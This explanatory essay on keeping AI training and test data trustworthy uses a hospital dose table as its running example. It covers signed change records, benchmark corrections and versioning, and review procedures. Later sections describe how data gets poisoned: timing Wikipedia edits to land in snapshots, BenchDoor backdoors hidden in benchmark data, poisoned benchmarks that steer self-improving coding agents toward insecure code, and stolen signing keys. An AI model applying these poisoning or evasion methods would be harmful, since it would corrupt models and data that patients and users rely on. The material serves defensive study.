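The test set is much easier to protect in this respect. If the hospital corrects it twice a year and somebody attacks it once in ten years, one mismatch in 21 is an attack even without signed records, so every mismatch is worth investigating fully.

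### What six security agencies recommend

The NSA guidance of May 2025, which five other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand helped to write, recommends records of this kind. It is advice rather than law. Four of its measures concern changes to data:

- The owner signs the original data, and whoever revises it signs the revision.
- A signed, append-only record lists all changes, so that no single party can alter the data undetected.
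- When somebody permanently alters an item, for example by cropping an image, the database stores the result as a new entry and documents the change.
- If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, developers abort the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies wrote the third measure for *data augmentation*, creating extra training examples by slightly altering existing ones. It would work just as well for correcting a reference answer, because the old answer would remain available for comparison.

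The first measure requires a signature only from the person who made the change, so an insider could falsify a dose, sign it and still comply. The signature would help investigators identify the insider later, but requiring a second person's approval might stop the false dose from reaching a patient. The advice on signatures also omits evaluation sets, which need them at least as much as training data does.

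The guidance's rule that gradual change is probably natural *data drift*, and abrupt change more likely an attack, is as unreliable for tables and test sets as it is at the bedside. Both honest and malicious changes can happen at either speed:

| Speed | Honest change | Malicious change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Doctors slowly adopt a new drug | An intruder falsifies one dose a month |
| Abrupt | A data supplier switches from miles to kilometres | An intruder doubles every dose overnight |

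The guidance gives a switch from miles to kilometres as an example of drift, but that switch would multiply every distance by 1.6 from one day to the next, so anyone who applied the rule would suspect an attack. The rule can also miss an attack, because someone who alters four reference answers out of 400 moves a model's score by only one percentage point. It may help staff decide which alarm to investigate first, since a large, sudden change can do more harm in an hour, but they should not use it to dismiss a small change.

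### When the unchanged file is the wrong one

A test set can need many honest corrections. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI, had 350 problems in its first version, according to the group's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores.

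Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original set. Anyone who had recorded the digest of version 1 would have got a match at every check, although 147 of its problems were faulty. An evaluator who rejected the new file because its digest differed would have kept using the faulty problems.

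In Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. A perfect model marked wrong on all 19 would have scored 62 per cent. On the corrected problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). After the corrections, scores rose for all models, but their ranking stayed similar.

The evidence that the revision was an honest correction is that Epoch AI announced the review a month ahead, published the number of changes, disclosed OpenAI's funding and kept version 1 available for comparison. An outsider who saw only the data might well have suspected tampering, because the revision changed more than two fifths of the problems in one day and raised scores. OpenAI, whose models are evaluated on the benchmark, had also funded it and has exclusive access to part of it.

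Outsiders still have to take most of the corrections on trust, because only 12 of the problems are public. The changelog entry for version 2 does not include a digest of either version. If Epoch AI published a salted commitment to each version, it could later prove to an auditor which problems it had used for a given score, without revealing them to everyone else.

A test can also stop working when nobody has changed its files. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. They and the benchmark's maintainers repaired 28 tasks. Twelve of these had problems with drift, meaning that software packages, web pages or online services they relied on had changed since the tasks were released. A digest of each task's own files would not have revealed these changes.

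The repair removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned it to a particular version. A manifest can then include that version's digest. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents before and after all the repairs. Some scores rose by more than 10 percentage points and some agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, but the two rankings were very similar overall.

### Release rules

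Many benchmark maintainers handle corrections by never altering a published version. Three recent benchmarks do this in different ways. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) presents lexEN-v1, which tests whether a model can pick the right dictionary sense of a word. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tests models that detect faults in electricity grids. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes the upkeep of a large collection of tests for embedding models.

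| Benchmark | Described by | What a correction leads to | Which old scores remain comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| lexEN-v1 | Philippov and colleagues | A separate version 2 with its own hash | Those from the same version |
| EvEMTBench | Oelhaf and colleagues | A new version number if labels, metrics or data splits change | All those that the change does not affect |
| MTEB | Chung and colleagues | A new dataset version, tied to an exact revision at its source | Those with the same recorded versions |

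Comparing scores only within one version is the simplest rule, but it can be expensive. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) describes a test of 108 long tasks that an AI agent carries out on a desktop computer, and reports results for a single release, v2026.06.24. The best-scoring agent cost about $72 a task, or nearly $7,800 in total. If the maintainers corrected a single task, a full set of scores from the new release would cost that much again for this agent alone, unless testers reused its results on the other 107.

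EvEMTBench allows results to be reused when an update doesn't affect them. Its version 1.1.0 changed the data splits for experiments in which a model trains on one electricity grid and is applied to another. Results from experiments on a single grid kept their old label, 1.0.0, because nothing in those experiments had changed. This saves computing time, but the maintainers have to judge correctly which results a change affects. Separate digests for the parts of the benchmark make that judgement easier to check.

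A published score should come with both a version number and a digest of the data, because a maintainer can forget to raise the version number or raise the wrong part of it, whereas anyone can recompute the digest from the data. Software developers usually reserve the first part of a version number for changes that could break existing work. Chung and colleagues admit that they sometimes made such changes to MTEB in minor releases, which confused and frustrated regular users.

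The rules of *f2x50* (2026), a benchmark for translating old Fortran programs into other languages, forbid silent changes to its inputs or error tolerance. Every correction raises the version number and appears in the changelog.

These rules prevent silent changes, but a dishonest maintainer could follow all of them and publish a false correction under a new version number, so somebody also has to review the content.

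### Honest corrections that favour one model

How a maintainer chooses which answers to review can bias the result even when every correction is right. Suppose eight of the hospital panel's 400 reference answers are wrong. A supplier's model gave the right answer in four of those cases and the same wrong answer as the panel in the other four. Overall, it matched the panel on 376 cases, four short of the pass mark of 380.

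The supplier asks the panel to look again at the 24 cases in which its model disagreed with the reference answers. The panel honestly corrects the four reference answers it finds to be wrong, which raises the model's score from 376 to 380, and the model passes. If the panel had reviewed all 400 cases, it would also have corrected the four wrong reference answers that the model had matched. The score would have stayed at 376, and the model would have failed.

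This problem arose on a larger scale in lexEN, which started with 4,917 items that other researchers had already corrected once. Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered each item, and an item went to human review if at least six of them disputed its label. Three professional lexicographers independently reviewed the 363 flagged items without seeing the existing labels or the senses the models had chosen.

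Philippov and colleagues had fixed the decision rule in advance. If at least two of the three lexicographers chose the same sense, that sense became the label, and if at least two found the item unanswerable or all three chose different senses, the item was dropped. The rule changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one typical correction, all three lexicographers decided that "the past week" meant any seven days in a row, whereas the old label required them to start on a Sunday.

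The voting rule makes it hard for one dishonest reviewer to change a label, but it does not remove selection bias. Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that every correction moved a label towards a sense that at least one leading language model preferred, so they checked whether models from outside the selection panel also gained. The review screen highlighted senses that earlier annotators or the models had found plausible. This may have influenced the lexicographers, even though their instructions warned against relying on the highlighting.

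The hospital can avoid the bias by reviewing all 400 cases. For a much larger set, where this would be impractical, the maintainers could add a random sample of unflagged items to the review and use its error rate to estimate how many mistakes remain in the other unflagged items.

### A revision procedure

Suppose a doctor notices that the reference answer for case 217 is level 3 and should be level 2. The hospital could handle the correction in five steps:

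1. **Proposal.** The doctor writes down the old answer, the new answer, her reason and the digest of the version she wants to correct.
2. **Review.** A panel member who does not know how any model answered case 217 decides whether she is right, and signs the proposal if so.
3. **Second approval.** Another person checks and signs the same proposal. The release program requires valid signatures from two different people on its list.
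4. **Release.** The program applies the approved change to a clean copy of version 1 and hashes the result. The manifest for version 2 includes the digest of the previous manifest, and version 1 goes into an archive.
5. **Rescoring.** The hospital recalculates the score of every model it is still considering, and gives the version number with each score.

If *F*₁ is the old file and Δ is the signed list of changes, the digest of version 2 must be

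*d*₂ = *H*( apply(Δ, *F*₁) )

An auditor with the old file and the list can repeat this calculation. If somebody also makes an unapproved edit to case 218, the digest will not match. The auditor can also see what the two people approved, which a signature on the finished file alone would not show.

A second approver helps most if the two people work independently. If each then misses one false change in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred. The second person may check less carefully after seeing the first signature, so the program should hide that signature until both have decided.

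A second review takes almost no time for the test set, which has perhaps two corrections a year. For operational data with 200 changes a week, reviews of five minutes each would take about 17 hours a week. The hospital might require a second review only for changes involving higher doses or dangerous drugs, and check a random sample of the rest.

A reviewer has to confirm that the error is real and that the proposed change fixes it. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench dealt only with the symptom, for example by loosening the scoring rule until the failing answer passed. In one task, the scoring program required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions did not mention this. The maintainers kept the requirement and added it to the instructions.

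After each repair, an automated check rebuilt the task and ran the known correct solution. Checking that wrong answers still fail is just as important. The release that raised the banking refund to $14.50 also stopped penalising agents for a harmless extra look-up. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports a replay in which the new version accepted the extra look-up and still rejected an agent that opened an account nobody had asked for.

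AI models can help find errors, but they should not approve the corrections. Buchanan and colleagues report that their AI-assisted audit had a precision of 57.1 per cent and a recall of 71.4 per cent against the final list of 28 repaired tasks. It therefore flagged 35 tasks, 20 of which needed repair, and missed eight. Its true performance may be worse, because the audit helped to produce the list. In their procedure, an agent may draft a repair, but a human maintainer decides whether to accept it.

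**Rescoring old results.** If only the reference answer has changed, the hospital can compare its stored replies with the new answer. In October 2026, *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, corrected one answer about acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline and rescored 28 models without rerunning them. It could not rescore runs in which the model had been given the rule, presumably because the old rule was in the prompt, and left those results blank.

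If the question itself has changed, the models have to answer it again. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two FrontierMath problems. One error was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers. The other was in the problem's wording, so it reran the models that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4. Rerunning only those models saved money, but a weaker model that could have solved the corrected problem couldn't gain the mark. One mark was worth about two percentage points, since Tier 4 had 48 private problems.

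The hospital should also decide before the test which version will count. If a later correction moves a model across the pass mark, the supplier and its rivals will disagree about which score to use. The contract could say, for example, that the version in force on the day of the test counts and that the corrected score will be reported beside it. Nobody would then have any incentive to propose or block a correction to change whether a model passes.

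### Deletion required by law

An append-only record conflicts with a duty to delete data. The NSA guidance recommends append-only databases where feasible, but notes that owners may need to delete old material that is no longer relevant. A legal order to delete data is harder to accommodate, because the owner cannot refuse it or keep a private copy.

Suppose case 90 in the test set describes a real patient, and the hospital has to delete her record. If the hospital has only one digest for the whole file, nobody can check the old version any more, because the hospital can no longer reproduce its original bytes. If each case has its own digest, the hospital can delete the description and keep the digest, and an auditor can still check the other 399 cases against the old signed list or Merkle root.

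Someone could still use the remaining digest to confirm a guess about the patient, so each case needs its own salt, which the hospital deletes with the record. The public log should contain only digests and a signed note of the deletion, with no patient data in either.

Deletion can also change a result. A model that matched the panel on 380 of 400 cases scores exactly 95 per cent. If case 90 was one of the 380, deleting it leaves the model with 379 out of 399, or 94.99 per cent, and the model fails. An insider who knew which cases a model had got right could use a false deletion request to make it fail. A deletion request should therefore need the same two approvals as a correction and include a reference to the legal order.

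If a technician restores last month's backup after a disk failure, case 90 will return. Comparing the restored data with the current manifest will reveal this, if somebody does so before using the data.

### Pipelines that sign everything

Some organisations give the signing key to an automated pipeline, which signs every change that reaches it. Nearly all honest changes then have a signed record, so there are almost no false alarms. But the pipeline also signs any malicious change that enters it. A hospital that did this would see no alarm and might conclude that it was safe.

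The pipeline's signature shows only which software processed the change, so the hospital can use a separate key for approval. The pipeline uses its own key to sign a statement that it built version 49 from certain inputs, and a pharmacist approves the changes with a key that the pipeline cannot use. Likewise, an AI agent that edits the data should be able to propose changes but have no access to the approval key.

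If there are too many changes for people to approve, the hospital can limit what the pipeline may do alone. It might let the pipeline add a new package size for a drug but not change a dose, and it might hold back any batch with more than 50 changes. A pharmacist can then inspect a random sample of the rest. If she checks 5 per cent of the changes and an attacker has made one false change, she has a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. If the attacker has made ten, she has a 40 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

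### Emergency fixes

Suppose a nurse finds at two in the morning that the table gives ten times the correct dose of a drug. Waiting until morning for a second approver could harm a patient, but an attacker would also choose a route that skips approval.

For emergencies, the hospital can let the pharmacist on duty block a drug's entry with a single signature, so that the triage system prompts staff to look up the dose by hand. Entering a new dose would still take two signatures. An attacker who stole the pharmacist's key could make doses unavailable, which is dangerous and would need a quick response, but could not replace a correct dose with a false one.

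Each emergency change should alert the chief pharmacist and require a review the next day. The entry should stay blocked until two people have approved a replacement, because letting an unreviewed change expire automatically would bring back the dangerous dose.

Sometimes the quickest fix is to go back to last week's table. The triage system will reject the old file because its version number is too low. Staff should not switch off that check, but they can publish the old content as a new version with a new signature. If version 49 contains the error, version 50 can have the same doses as version 48, and the record will show who decided to go back.

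## Harmful data that passes a valid check

Data can be signed by the proper procedure, pass a valid check and still be harmful. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of backdoors in the memory components of language models, includes a program that checks a model's files against a signed manifest before loading them. The program rejected a poisoned model and identified the six altered arrays of numbers. It cannot detect harmful files that the producer has signed, a break-in at the signing system, or changes made after the check. Checks on datasets have the same weaknesses, and an honest publisher may also collect text that somebody else has already poisoned.

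### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia offers developers snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia, instead of letting them crawl its live pages for training data. The English edition makes one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. If the publisher then hashes the snapshot, the digest covers any vandalism in it. In split-view poisoning, by contrast, the image changes after the publisher has seen it, so a hash made early enough reveals the change.

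Carlini and colleagues produced the NSA guidance's figure of 6.5 per cent for the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison. They worked out how precisely the attacker could predict when the copying program would reach an article, and how long a malicious edit would survive.

The program copies articles in order of their identification numbers, in several parallel jobs, and takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the speed hardly changes from one run to the next. If the previous run started at *s*₀ and reached article *i* at *s*ᵢ, and the current run starts at *t*₀, the program will copy the article at about

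*t*ᵢ ≈ *t*₀ + (*s*ᵢ − *s*₀)

Snapshots do not record *s*ᵢ, but the public edit history narrows it down, because each article was copied after the last edit the snapshot includes and before the first edit it lacks. By combining the edits to neighbouring articles, the researchers estimated each copying time to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next run were accurate to within about half an hour.

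"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates how long malicious Wikipedia edits last by searching 18 months of edits for the comments that editors usually leave when undoing a change. About 32 per cent of the undone edits had lasted more than an hour. An attacker who edits too early will probably have the edit undone before the snapshot is taken, and one who edits too late will miss the snapshot. With the best timing, 6.5 per cent of articles would have entered the snapshot with a malicious edit.

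The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent figure without making any edits, for ethical reasons. They chose the best timing with hindsight, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on editing and bans on abusive addresses to keep anyone from reaching that figure. But they also assumed only one attempt per article and, wherever they were unsure of the timing, used the time least favourable to an attacker. The same method gave between 0.95 and 25.3 per cent for other languages, and 22 of the 35 editions they examined were easier to poison than the English one.

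An attacker may need far less than 6.5 per cent. Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with 250 documents. If 6.5 per cent of edits got through, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to place that many, which is a lot for one account but not for a few hundred. But their documents contained gibberish, which would be easier to spot than a plausible false sentence.

Carlini and colleagues suggest copying Wikipedia's articles in random order, so that nobody can time an edit to the moment an article is copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a 24-hour run would copy a malicious edit only about one time in ten. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it, which would help more than a hash. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a one-day hold would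 leave about a fifth as many as a five-minute hold. These percentages cover only vandalism that somebody eventually found. Neither measure would stop a subtle error in an article that few people read.

The publisher should sign the snapshot after the hold. The signature is still useful if a false article gets through. If each developer's training manifest includes the snapshot's digest, the manifests will show which models were trained on that snapshot once the article is discovered. The hospital could do the same with guideline passages from outside sources, holding them for a day before signing, with a faster route for urgent safety warnings.

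### When the publisher is the attacker

A delay does not protect against a publisher who intends the harm. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies publishers whose poisoned data raises a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on it. Most of the examples are genuine, and the rest teach the model to misbehave whenever the input has a certain feature. In one experiment, the model learned to classify any post about AI as negative.

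The experiments covered three tasks (answering multiple-choice questions, judging the mood of social media posts, and responding to questions that sound dangerous but are not) on two small models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The attacker poisoned between 2 and 10 per cent of the examples, depending on the task. The attacker controlled the training data, the benchmark's test set or both, which gave 30 combinations of task, model and method. The score rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per cent of new inputs with the chosen feature.

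| What the attacker supplied | What the developer trained on | Gain in score (percentage points) | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | That data | 2.3 to 37.3 | 92–100% |
| Test set | The test questions themselves | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87–100% |
| Test set | Rewritten test questions | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94–100% |
| Test set | Rewritten questions, without those closest to the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90–100% |
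| Training data and test set | The training data | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82–100% |

The biggest gains are the least surprising, since a model trained on the test questions will do well on them whether or not they are poisoned. The first row is more worrying because the developer did nothing wrong and the test set was clean.

In every row, the attack works only because the supplied data enters training. Testing a model on a poisoned benchmark doesn't change the model, so the hospital could do this without creating a backdoor, though false reference answers would distort the score. The danger to the hospital is that a supplier may have trained the model on such data to improve its results.

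Testing is less distinct from training for an AI agent that rewrites its own instructions and tools in response to its test results. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes attacks on three such coding agents. The attacker could not edit the agents and only supplied poisoned benchmarks for them to improve on, aiming to make later versions write insecure code on unrelated tasks. Some attempts succeeded and others failed, all without changing the underlying language models.

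Statistical screening did badly in Wu and colleagues' tests. One filter looked for text to which a language model assigned low probability, and the other for examples whose answers the model still predicted poorly after some training. When the first was set to flag at most 5 per cent of clean examples, it caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the poison in the other two tasks. The second failed because the poisoned examples almost always looked less suspicious than the clean ones. Presumably they follow a simple rule that the model learns quickly. Wu and colleagues say that flagging the examples the model predicts well may help instead, and on their figures this would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But the developer would first have to train a model on the poisoned data, and an attacker who expected this filter could adapt.

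Reading some of the data may work better. Every poisoned example had a wrong answer, so if 5 per cent of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 60 examples has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. The person checking the sample might mistake it for an ordinary error, since benchmarks that nobody has tampered with also contain plenty of wrong answers. Looking at more examples could show whether the wrong answers have something in common.

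Wu and colleagues ran each combination only once and did not measure whether developers would adopt the data. The attack was also much weaker when the model was trained on pairs of better and worse answers, with the backdoor working at most 30 per cent of the time.

A hash check passes in all these cases, since the developer receives exactly what the publisher made. The signature identifies someone to hold responsible only if the name belongs to an organisation with a reputation to lose, because anybody can open a new account and sign with it.

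### Valid keys in the wrong hands

An insider can enter harmful data without faking its source. After Disney dismissed a menu production manager in 2024, he broke into the system that prints menus for its restaurants. According to 404 Media's *Fired Employee Allegedly Hacked Disney World's Menu System*, the criminal complaint said he used passwords that still worked and marked dishes containing peanuts as safe for people with peanut allergies. Disney caught the false menus after printing them but before any reached a restaurant. The former manager pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him to pay $687,776.50 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Winter Garden Man Sentenced To 3 Years In Federal Prison*, 2025).

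Staff noticed the disruption when the fired Disney employee turned the menus' text into symbols, which made the whole system unusable, according to KSL's *Fired Disney employee gets 3 years in prison for hacking*. A single false allergen entry would have been much harder to notice. The case did not involve AI, but a false allergen entry is much like a false dose. If the system had automatically signed whatever an account holder saved, his changes would have had valid signatures. Cancelling his passwords on the day he left would have stopped him, and requiring a second person to approve allergen changes might have too.

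Something similar happened to a working AI system in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought theories about "white genocide" into its answers. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification". Somebody had bypassed the review process and changed Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the system reads before it answers. A prompt is operational data, and the change took effect without retraining.

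VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's promise to add checks on employees and publish its prompts. Outsiders can review a published prompt, but to catch another unauthorised one, somebody has to compare the published prompt with the one the server is using. A server that loaded only prompts with two valid approval signatures would reject unauthorised prompts automatically.

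Gan and Ghodsi cite a third case, at TikTok's owner ByteDance, as a reason to verify datasets and models before every use. It supports their argument less well than they suggest, because the alleged tampering was with code, not data. ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting the training of a research project's models by changing code in June and July 2024, and sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company said its official projects were unaffected. The intern repeatedly denied any wrongdoing, according to the South China Morning Post's report on the lawsuit. A dataset's digest would have matched throughout, although a digest of the training program might have revealed such a change.

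Outsiders can obtain valid signatures too. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript tools, all with valid Sigstore signatures. SLSA, a project that sets standards for building software securely, describes the attack in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026). The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated process ran the proposed code inside the trusted repository, which let them leave malicious code in a store of files that the release process later used. When the release process ran, the malicious code took the process's login token from memory and used it to sign the packages.

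The signatures correctly identified the repository and the release process, so a user who checked for the expected signer would still have accepted the packages. Three weeks later, intruders took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account, bypassed code review and published at least 32 malicious packages with valid build records, according to Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks.

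These were attacks on software, but an automated process that builds and signs a dataset could fail in the same way. Several measures would help:

- The process that builds the data should have no access to the signing token.
- A second organisation can rebuild the dataset from the same sources on its own machines. If the build is repeatable, a different digest means that something went wrong in one of the two.
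- Somebody should watch for odd releases. Both of the runs that published the TanStack packages had ended in failure, and SLSA estimates that an alert on releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

If a thief signs data with a stolen identity, the signature names the victim rather than the thief. Signatures still help with the clean-up, because a public log of them shows what was signed with the stolen identity and when, so users can withdraw those versions and keep the rest.

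### Changes after the check

An insider can also alter a program after it has passed inspection. *Hacking Lottery Machines* (Schneier, 2016) describes one such case, involving a former security director of the US Multi-State Lottery Association. Investigators alleged that he had arranged for a lottery's random-number program to produce predictable numbers on three days of the year, and that the program was altered after the machine had passed a security audit. According to the ABA Journal, they recovered one of the programs, repeated old draws and got the same winning numbers. Comparing the program's digest with that of the audited version before each draw would have revealed such an alteration, provided someone other than the security director made the comparison.

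With an AI agent, the gap between check and use may last only a second or two. The hospital's agent might look up a dose, spend two seconds composing an order, and send it just after a pharmacist has withdrawn that dose. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks for AI assistants, such as banking and managing a calendar. In 56 of them, a later step relied on information from an earlier step being unchanged.

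They tried three defences: rewording the user's request, watching for risky pairs of steps, and joining each such pair into a single operation. Together these reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable gap from 12 to 8 per cent, or from about eight to five of 66 runs, which could easily be chance. Joining the steps had a clearer effect, shortening the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The monitoring detected at most a quarter of the risky sequences. These results measure opportunities for an attack, since nobody attacked the agents. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) listed only one other study of the problem, which found it in ten web-browsing agents.

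The hospital can avoid most of the risk without changing the agent. Each order could include the version number of the dose table the agent used, and the pharmacy's server could refuse any order based on an old version. The server would check the version and accept the order in one step, so the table could not change in between.

Data can also change once it is in memory. In *GPUHammer* (2025), researchers flipped bits in a GPU's memory by rapidly reading neighbouring rows, which cut models' accuracy by up to 80 per cent. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error-correcting memory does not reliably prevent this. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, checks data as it arrives on the GPU, so it cannot catch changes made afterwards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes rechecking models frequently, which limits how long an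 altered model can keep running but does not undo the answers it has already given.

Sometimes the data stays the same but the software that reads it changes. For example, a new version of a spreadsheet library might read a blank dose as zero. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that records details of the software environment along with a model file's digest, and compares both before loading the file. The check took 3.3 seconds for a one-gigabyte file, so a similar check on a small dose table would cause no noticeable delay.

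All these checks rely on a checking program that nobody has tampered with. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed in a 1984 lecture how hard that can be to establish. A *compiler* turns source code into software a computer can run. Thompson described one that secretly adds a backdoor to certain programs and copies this behavior into every new version of itself. Someone could read all the source code and find nothing wrong.

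An intruder on the hospital's test server can defeat the check much more easily, by replacing the checking script. Moving the check to a second machine helps only if that machine receives the same bytes the test server uses. Otherwise the intruder can keep a clean copy of the file and send that for inspection.

Secure hardware offers a partial solution. A security chip can hash each program before it starts and sign the digests with a key that never leaves the chip. Another machine can then compare the digests with an approved list. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running Sentry inside a *secure enclave*, a protected part of the GPU, to avoid having to assume that the user's computer is safe. The chip's signature shows which programs started, but not whether they had flaws or whether someone took control of one after it started.

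Signed records of each check are still useful after an attack if they come from a machine the intruder did not control. If a dose table passed at nine o'clock and failed at ten, and nobody tampered with the check, staff know to start by reviewing patients treated in that hour. They also need to review earlier patients, because an intruder could have changed a dose and restored it between two earlier checks.
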